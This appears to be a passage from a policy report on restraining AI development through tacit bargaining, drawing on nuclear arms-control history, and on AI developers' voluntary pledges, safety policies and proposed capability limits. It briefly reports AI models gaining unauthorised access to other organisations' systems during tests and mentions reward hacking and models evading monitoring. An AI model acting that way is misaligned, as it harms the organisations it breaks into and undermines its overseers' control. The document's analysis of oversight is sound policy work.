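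A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. The September 2026 summit also produced a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Regular tests of the AI channel, like the hourly tests of the Cold War hotline, would at least show whether anyone was answering.

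## Restraint and cooperation without any agreement

Governments can restrain themselves without signing anything. One government acts, another sees this and responds in kind, and either can stop at any time. The United States and the Soviet Union made the most sweeping nuclear cuts in history this way in 1991. They had tried something similar with nuclear tests three decades earlier, but it collapsed.

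### Bargaining through actions

In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke describe tacit bargaining as an attempt to change another state's policy through one's own behaviour rather than through diplomacy. For example, a country at war may hold back its chemical weapons, hoping that the enemy will do the same.

The other side has to be able to see a unilateral act. The act should also be reversible, because a state that moves first may find that nobody follows. And it has to involve some sacrifice, since a rival will ignore a gesture that a hostile state would make just as readily. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, because an act that is easy to undo usually means giving up little.

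In 1985, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothballing half its bombers. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent. Soviet satellites could have seen the earth over the silos, which American engineers could have removed to reverse the measure.

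A rival may match only part of a state's restraint. Downs and Rocke simulated arms races in which some states practised "cautious reciprocity", meeting a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Suppose two states each build 100 missiles a year and one of them cuts to 60. A cautious rival would cut to 80. The first state then has to decide whether the smaller cut is a friendly reply or a refusal.

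Misjudgment makes this harder. If the rival overestimates the first state's production by 15 percent, a cut to 90 looks like 103.5, which is more than the rival builds. The first state would have to cut below about 87 to appear to be building less. Downs and Rocke allowed for some bias in their simulation and noted that a larger one would make tacit bargaining almost impossible. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson add deliberate deception, poor intelligence and problems of control to the sources of uncertainty. Gestures of restraint also don't help if the rival would rather race even if the other side stopped.

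### The nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts to American tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. Koch (2018) recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that Bush told the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, only hours beforehand. Eight days later, an American team flew to Moscow to press for a positive response. Shortly after it landed, Soviet officials handed its leader the speech Gorbachev would give that evening, which matched most of the cuts. In January 1992, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russia, announced further steps a day apart.

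| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces' artillery and short-range missiles | Destroy all the warheads, about 2,100 | Destroy all the warheads, and nuclear mines |
| Tactical weapons on ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy about half | Remove all, destroy a third |
| Long-range forces | Take bombers and some older missiles off alert; cancel mobile missiles | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert; cancel a small mobile missile |

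The American nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. START, a treaty on long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, did not enter into force until December 1994.

The 1991 cuts were an unusually easy case for tacit bargaining. Both sides gave up less than they appeared to. The US Senate had already voted against funding the mobile missiles that Bush cancelled, Gorbachev's list included submarines that the Soviet Union was due to scrap anyway, and Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert. Both governments also badly wanted the cuts, because after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August they feared losing control of small nuclear weapons scattered across the disintegrating Soviet Union. The United States was prepared to carry out most of its own measures whatever the Soviet Union did.

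Neither side could inspect the other's cuts. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, point out that the presidents promised cuts as shares of their stockpiles without saying how many weapons they had. The two governments also disagreed about what moving weapons to "central storage" meant. The Americans expected depots far from the bases where the missiles, ships and aircraft were. The Russians meant depots under a particular department of the defence ministry, some of which were at military bases.

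Cooperation then weakened. The two sides began by exchanging detailed progress reports, but Russia's became less informative until the exchange stopped. In 2004 Russia said it had almost fulfilled its pledges, and six months later it said they were not binding, but in 2018 its foreign ministry called them fully relevant. The American government concluded in 2020 that Russia was breaking its pledge to eliminate its ground forces' nuclear warheads, but Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that a later American review found Russia in compliance. Such disputes are hard to settle without agreed numbers or inspections.

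Even so, most of the weapons were eliminated. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial estimate that the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991, in which case the reductions would have left about 5,000 by the early 2000s. They consider these reductions deeper than any treaty has achieved. Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty, which might have settled what "central storage" meant. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months.

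### The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that Soviet tests had continued. His offer allowed him to resume testing at once, but he did not. The Soviet tests stopped, and the moratorium survived.

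Both countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but underground tests were harder to detect. That summer, experts from both sides had agreed on a monitoring system, relying largely on data from a single underground explosion. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that further American tests in October showed that the system was less capable than the experts had thought. Inspectors on the ground could have helped, but according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspections would lead to spying and expose how much it had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

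Eisenhower let the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons expire at the end of 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he said the United States was free to test but would announce any resumption first. Even without the American pledge, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested for the next 20 months.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device in the atmosphere. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes President John F. Kennedy as saying the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". The United States resumed testing two weeks later. Burr and Montford (2003) attribute the return to testing to pressure on both sides, including American pressure to test small battlefield weapons.

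The moratorium stopped explosions but not preparations for them, and the United States openly continued its weapons research and laboratory experiments. A pause in training large AI models would have the same weakness. A government could halt the training runs that others might notice, keep building data centres and improving its algorithms, and restart ahead of a rival that had taken the pause more seriously.

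### Unconditional and conditional promises

Most of Bush's cuts in 1991 were unconditional, while Eisenhower's offer in 1958 depended on Soviet behaviour. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, explain why the difference matters. In the race between two states described earlier, suppose A promises restraint whatever B does. B then gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself, so it races. If A instead promises restraint only if B does the same, B gets 3 from joint restraint and 1 from a joint race, so it restrains itself.

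A conditional promise of restraint is harder to make believable than an unconditional one, because the state has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. If state A makes such a promise to state B, B has to believe both that A will hold back if B does and that A will race if B does not. A also has to know what B is doing. An unconditional promise requires less, and it makes sense when a state would benefit from its own restraint anyway.

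Several conditional promises can add up to something like a treaty. Dafoe and colleagues cite a compact among American states, each of which promises its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have done the same. Governments could try this with AI by each passing a limit on training that took effect only when countries hosting, say, 90 percent of the largest data centres had passed an equivalent one. No country would have to limit its training first, but a country with more than 10 percent of those data centres could block the scheme.

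### How a country with powerful AI could reassure others

If one country seemed about to build AI that could overwhelm every other state, its rivals might attack before it finished. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival.

A public promise is the simplest way to reassure rivals, but in the model it deters an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have little need of other countries' trust. Spending money up front to show good faith works no better, because an aggressive government would pay too. It has the most to gain from keeping its rivals calm until they can no longer stop it.

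They therefore look for ways to put American assets at risk or take options away. The table gives some of their proposals.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that developers train models to follow | Models would refuse to help overwhelm another country | Developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably |
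| Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Opponents could object in time | A short attack without troops might fall outside the law |
| Keep AI chips in a country the United States does not control, and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them after an American attack | The United States might take them back, or be too rich to miss them |
| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | They would be useless for a first strike | Either side might fool the sensors, and the United States might keep other weapons |
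| Shut down vital military data centres automatically after an American first strike | Attacking would damage the attacker | A false alarm could trigger the shutdown |

A president's sincere assurance is weak evidence of how the next president would behave, or how the same president would behave with far more power. A rival would also have to confirm that no secret models existed, and that a model which refused to help with an attack would not help build another model that would.

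Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance when rivals are uncertain that the United States will become dominant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if the United States overwhelmed it and 20 if it went to war first. It attacks only if it thinks the risk of being overwhelmed is above 20 percent. It sees a 70 percent chance that AI can bring such dominance, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get there first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would abuse its dominance. The combined risk is about 25 percent, so the rival attacks. If reassurance lowers the chance of abuse to 40 percent, the combined risk falls just below 20 percent and the rival does not attack. A rival that was certain of American dominance would need far more reassurance.

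The chips, weapons and automatic shutdowns are far from current policy, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. Congress could tighten its control over first strikes sooner, but a rival might not be reassured, because the Trump administration maintained that its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme did not need congressional approval.

### Domestic law as restraint

A government can also restrain companies through its own laws without promising anything to other governments. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce the risks. The act also covers foreign companies whose services affect Korean users, and large foreign providers with no office in the country must appoint a local representative.

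Foreign developers have a reason to comply if they want Korean customers and good relations with Korean regulators. The fines add little incentive, since the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government said it would not impose any for at least the first year. A larger market with heavier penalties, such as the EU, has more influence over what foreign companies do.

Other governments can read a law and watch whether regulators apply it, so a law is easier to judge than a private decision to hold back. But South Korea's Act exempts AI used solely for defence or national security, so it offers a military rival little reassurance. The National Assembly can also repeal it by an ordinary vote, and no other state would have grounds to object.

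### Unofficial scientific dialogues

Scientists can work out common positions before their governments are ready to. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China and Western countries since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" for AI. They said, among other things, that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass destruction.

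The statement does not bind any government. Officials can use its ideas without conceding anything to a rival, but they can just as easily ignore it, and the scientists who signed it cannot make a developer comply.

Such contacts are more useful when they produce evidence. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration continued testing. The following year a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The scientists thus helped show that the Soviet Union was not testing, without an agreement between the two governments. The United States still did not stop its own tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

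### When acting alone beats a weak declaration

Acting alone is better than a weak declaration when a government would benefit even if no other government followed. A government can publish a test for dangerous capabilities or warn a rival about an escaped AI agent without waiting for a summit to agree on wording. It can also move quickly in an emergency, as Bush did in 1991.

Tacit bargaining is much less promising for limits on AI development, because restraint is easy to mistake for something else. A country that stops training larger models may be holding back, or it may lack the chips. If China slowed down, American officials might credit their export controls and tighten them further. China would then see its restraint punished and have little reason to continue.

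A declaration lets governments say what they are doing and why, although a vague one may not help much. A government acting alone can do the same by announcing what it is holding back, for how long, and what it would accept as reciprocation. Eisenhower's offer of August 1958 came close to this, and it began nearly three years in which the United States and the Soviet Union mostly refrained from nuclear testing.

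## What AI developers have promised, and what they have kept

AI developers, like governments, can bind themselves, make a looser promise or act without promising anything. They have mostly made looser promises, in public pledges since 2023 and in their own safety policies. Most leading developers published the policies they had promised, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI later loosened theirs.

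### Why a developer avoids binding limits

A developer that fears the risks of AI may still refuse a limit because its rivals might not accept one. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two states, since careless companies can take customers from careful ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a release by a month for extra testing costs a developer $50 million, plus $200 million in lost customers if its rivals don't delay too. The developer values the safer release at $100 million. It would lose $150 million by delaying alone but gain $50 million if everyone delayed, so it has good reason to oppose a rule that applies only to it and support one that applies to the whole industry.

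Some developers have resisted even voluntary delays. In May 2026, President Trump was about to sign an executive order asking developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks each phoned him to object that the wait would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Trump cancelled the signing, and the order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days.

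Rules can also become outdated. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies' older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models rather than on what happens during development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By then, several developers had found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A law copied from the older policies would have failed to cover much of this danger. The risk of outdated rules is a good reason to make laws easy to update, but a weaker reason to have none.

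A public promise can create legal liability too. Courts often judge negligence partly by what similar companies do, so Wildeford points out that a widely adopted safety practice can become evidence against a company that ignores it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note a more direct risk in California, where SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This is small for a leading developer, but it still gives companies a reason to promise less.

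### Why a developer may want rules for everyone

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In September, it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a real competitive cost. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its argument that shared standards would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

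OpenAI had already asked for binding rules. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law on the most capable AI systems, which would build on recent and pending state laws. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint appeared the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

Such requests may also serve a company's other interests. A single federal law would be easier to follow than many different state laws, and a large developer can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. A company risks little by calling for a law until a legislature takes up a specific bill. Still, OpenAI supported the executive order with the 90-day period while Meta and xAI opposed it, which suggests that OpenAI's interest in common rules was sincere.

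### Five pledges since 2023

Companies have joined five prominent sets of commitments, not counting the Paris Declaration of 2026, which some of them signed alongside governments.

| Pledge | Companies | Most demanding content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | Have internal and external testers look for dangers in major new models | None of its own |
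| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | Do not build or release a model if its risks cannot be kept below the company's threshold | None of its own |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than two dozen | Give regulators a risk framework that meets set criteria | A way to comply with binding law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Hire outside auditors and create a board committee on safety | None of its own |
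| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several, though reports differ on whether they signed | Keep humans in control of AI | None |

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first seven companies to join. They promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harm to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so the pledge did not apply to a model that only matched the best one available. The version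 for companies that joined in September 2023 covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The Seoul commitments were the first of the five under which a company might have to stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* quotes their central promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep its risks below a set threshold. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

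The EU's AI Act legally requires developers whose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to show that they have done so. Signatories by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code introduced "legal uncertainties" and measures that went beyond the Act.

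Meta refused to sign the code of practice but must still comply with the EU AI Act and show that it does so in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Combining a binding law with a voluntary code addresses several of the industry's objections. Rivals that sell in the EU face the same duties, officials can update a code more easily than a law, and companies that sign get a clearer idea of what regulators expect.

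### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord describes four layers of controls and audits.

The accord says the companies should first have "robust internal controls", though it does not define "robust". The controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems. The provision on hacking followed real failures. *Who Can Say No? (2026)* reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents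 in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

An internal team should then check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. This would be new for some signatories. Stelling and colleagues found nothing about internal audit in the 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI, Meta or Nvidia. The team would still work for the company it was checking, and the accord does not mention giving it the power to halt a training run.

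The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each company can choose its own, so it could look for a lenient one. The accord does not require the findings to be published. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

Finally, an independent committee of each company's board should receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems. The committee could challenge a chief executive who wanted to rush a release. It would be less independent at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

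The pact quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* introduces these layers with the words "we believe each company should implement". The article, by a former negotiator of security agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such statements false. A company that never hired an auditor could still truthfully say it believed that companies should. The pact uses "will" only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

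In the accord's one firmer sentence, quoted by the Tribune, the companies say that, whether or not the law requires these measures, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The sentence gives no deadline and no criteria for meeting the commitment.

The companies partly filled that gap on 3 December. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January as well. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing them are unknown.

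### Whether consumer law could enforce the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the accord may be more enforceable than it appears. Because the companies made their promises publicly, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a broken promise as it would against any other misleading claim to customers.

The argument works best for promises that an outsider can check. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had examined its controls, and no auditor had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder. The deadlines agreed in December are more specific than the accord itself, but they come from a White House statement. The FTC would have a stronger case if the companies repeated the deadlines in their own publicity.

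Even a successful case might have a limited effect. For a first deception of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company violates that order. A dangerous model could cause harm long before then. Enforcement also depends on the officials in charge. The Cato Institute worries that the accord sets no limits on how the government may enforce it, so an administration could punish companies it dislikes and ignore failures by its friends.

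### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge, a set of ten principles, came from confidential discussions that began when King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the principles on 4 December. One is that decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty must remain genuinely human decisions. Another calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself, and attacks on critical systems.

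It is unclear how the companies endorsed the principles. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among those to "sign on". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that companies helped draft the principles but that none formally signed. The difference matters little legally because the text contains no enforcement or reporting requirements. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says the principles are meant "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to offer human values against which people can judge their choices.

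The principles may still affect later negotiations, because campaigners can quote them when a company opposes a treaty on those red lines. They would be less useful against Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who attended in September but argued that each company should be responsible for safety rather than join a coordinated pause.

### Policies that developers can rewrite

Developers' own safety policies are usually more detailed than the joint pledges. They typically name dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* points out that the companies define safety, assess whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. The companies can also change those standards.

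Anthropic once promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said at the time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused and careless ones took the lead.

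That argument has some merit, because a developer that stops loses influence over how the technology develops. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise, and a commitment to pause is most useful when competition discourages pausing. By removing the commitment, Anthropic showed that such a promise lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it "may adjust" the requirements in its policy if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

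Google DeepMind went further. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its policy lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. The previous version had no such provision.

These clauses make sense if the danger is that people will misuse a model. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, withholding a similar one achieves little. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, since each additional model that might escape its developer's control is another possible source of disaster. Standards could also decline step by step. Suppose companies take turns releasing models, each 10 percent riskier than the last. Each increase is small, but after seven of them the risk has almost doubled.

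xAI made its policy less definite without clearly explaining why. In February 2025 it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August the commitment to outside testing had gone, and the policy said only that xAI "may notify" the authorities. The February draft had also included specific capability thresholds. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final policy dropped the thresholds a month later.

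Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which published extensive reasons for its change. An explanation lets outsiders argue with a decision, although they still can't prevent it.

Developers have also restrained themselves when no public pledge clearly required it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because the model could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause only a few months earlier. OpenAI's pause in September also appears to have been its own decision. Outsiders cannot count on either company to do the same again.

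### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

If competition leads developers to loosen their promises, they might do better to accept the same limit together. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a collective cap on how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to measure such a limit.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is common, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

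The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further major advances between about 0.70 and 0.68. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not go below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

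Altman supported the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports his view that the companies could discuss perplexity as part of the White House accord's promise to establish standards and best practices. They could therefore negotiate a limit at their regular meetings. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

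Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity alone would be a poor limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining perplexity.

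IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison of OpenAI's models. The capability index combines results from many tests, and a higher score is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, across three versions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in loss.

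Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a cap on pretraining might make them rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its developer wants. He would rather combine several approaches. Developers could test finished models for their capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and let outside auditors work on site. They could also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

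Pachocki had acknowledged some of these weaknesses, including that developers measure perplexity on different texts. He also wanted to use perplexity alongside other measurements, so he and Kaplan disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits. A harder problem is getting Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers to accept any limit. Competition authorities might also object if rivals agreed to hold back their products, although Altman has said that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

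OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept releasing more advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. These releases break no promise, since neither company has agreed to a limit and Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping. But they show that a general call to slow down commits a company to little.

### How researchers checked the promises

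Wang and colleagues studied the 16 companies that had joined the White House commitments. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately answered each question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed 76 percent of the time and settled the remaining answers by discussing them with the rest of the team.

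The average score was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had joined the commitments only in July 2024.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI made the most detailed recent check on the Seoul commitments. They scored each of the twelve published company safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

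The table shows the companies that appear in both studies, plus xAI and G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates.

| Company | Carried out White House commitments | Quality of safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
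| G42 | Did not join | 24% |
| xAI | Did not join | 16% |

Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had done what they said, while Stelling and colleagues compared the companies' written plans with a demanding ideal. The lower numbers in the second column therefore do not mean that companies broke more of their Seoul promises. Some of the judgments are also open to dispute. For example, SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

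A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54 percent. That is three times the median of 18 percent, so developers could improve their policies a great deal by adopting practices already in use. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already identified. Among the measures for reducing risks, the weakest were those for keeping control of a model that tried to act against its developer's wishes, where the median score was 6 percent.

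Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a framework by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two appear to be IBM and Samsung, which also signed but are not among the twelve that published. Companies were supposed to publish by the Paris summit of February 2025, and Wildeford describes a flurry of publications around that time. Having a deadline and an audience seems to have helped get at least the largest companies to publish.

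### Whether companies kept the cheap promises

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that companies more often kept promises that required little of them or helped their business. The table shows how many of the 16 companies provided evidence for some individual promises.

| Promise | Companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
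| Have internal testers look for dangers | 7 |
| Publish the results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the pledge | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 or 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company describes what its models can do, since this helps sell them. Joining a forum is also easy, and all 16 companies qualified through the same government-run consortium. Sharing private information with officials or testing for every listed danger takes more work and may reveal something embarrassing.

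The pattern has exceptions. Helping citizens understand AI should take fairly little effort, but no company earned the point for it. Marking AI-generated content requires technical work, but the eight companies with image or audio models averaged 84 percent on it, perhaps because many of them already followed a common industry standard. Publishing a framework also takes little effort, but two fifths of the Seoul signatories did not publish one. Whether a company has its own interest in keeping a commitment may matter more than how much work it takes.

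Because the scores are based on public documents, a company can also appear to have broken a costly promise that it kept without publicizing. Protecting model weights received one of the lowest averages, 17 or 23 percent depending on which of the study's two conflicting scores for the software company Palantir is right. Security is expensive, but companies also have good reasons not to publish the details, so a low score could mean either that a company did little or that it didn't disclose what it did.

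The same method can also overstate a company's performance. Meta earned a point on protecting children for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for promises without checking whether companies kept them. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its test results, despite having committed to share such results. Neither study shows what companies would have done without the pledges. Downs and colleagues identified the same problem with high compliance in treaties.

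Neither study tested the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to stop building or releasing a model whose risks a company could not control. To show that a company had broken this promise, an outsider would need to know that the model had crossed the company's threshold and that its safeguards were inadequate, but the company decides both itself. Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause without ever having publicly admitted that the commitment required it to stop.

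## Verification, exit and conditions that make binding terms easier to accept

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model has crossed its developer's own risk threshold, and governments would have similar trouble checking on each other under a treaty that limited AI. The treaty's drafters could ease some of the resulting fears by including checks that show a state whether its rival is cheating, exit clauses that let it leave if circumstances change, and conditions that delay its duties until other states accept the same duties or a danger appears.

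### Why states refuse inspections

Rival states could often save money by limiting their weapons together, yet they seldom agree to do so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states avoid these agreements because inspections would reveal more than compliance. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect.

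An agreement has to allow enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows that sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

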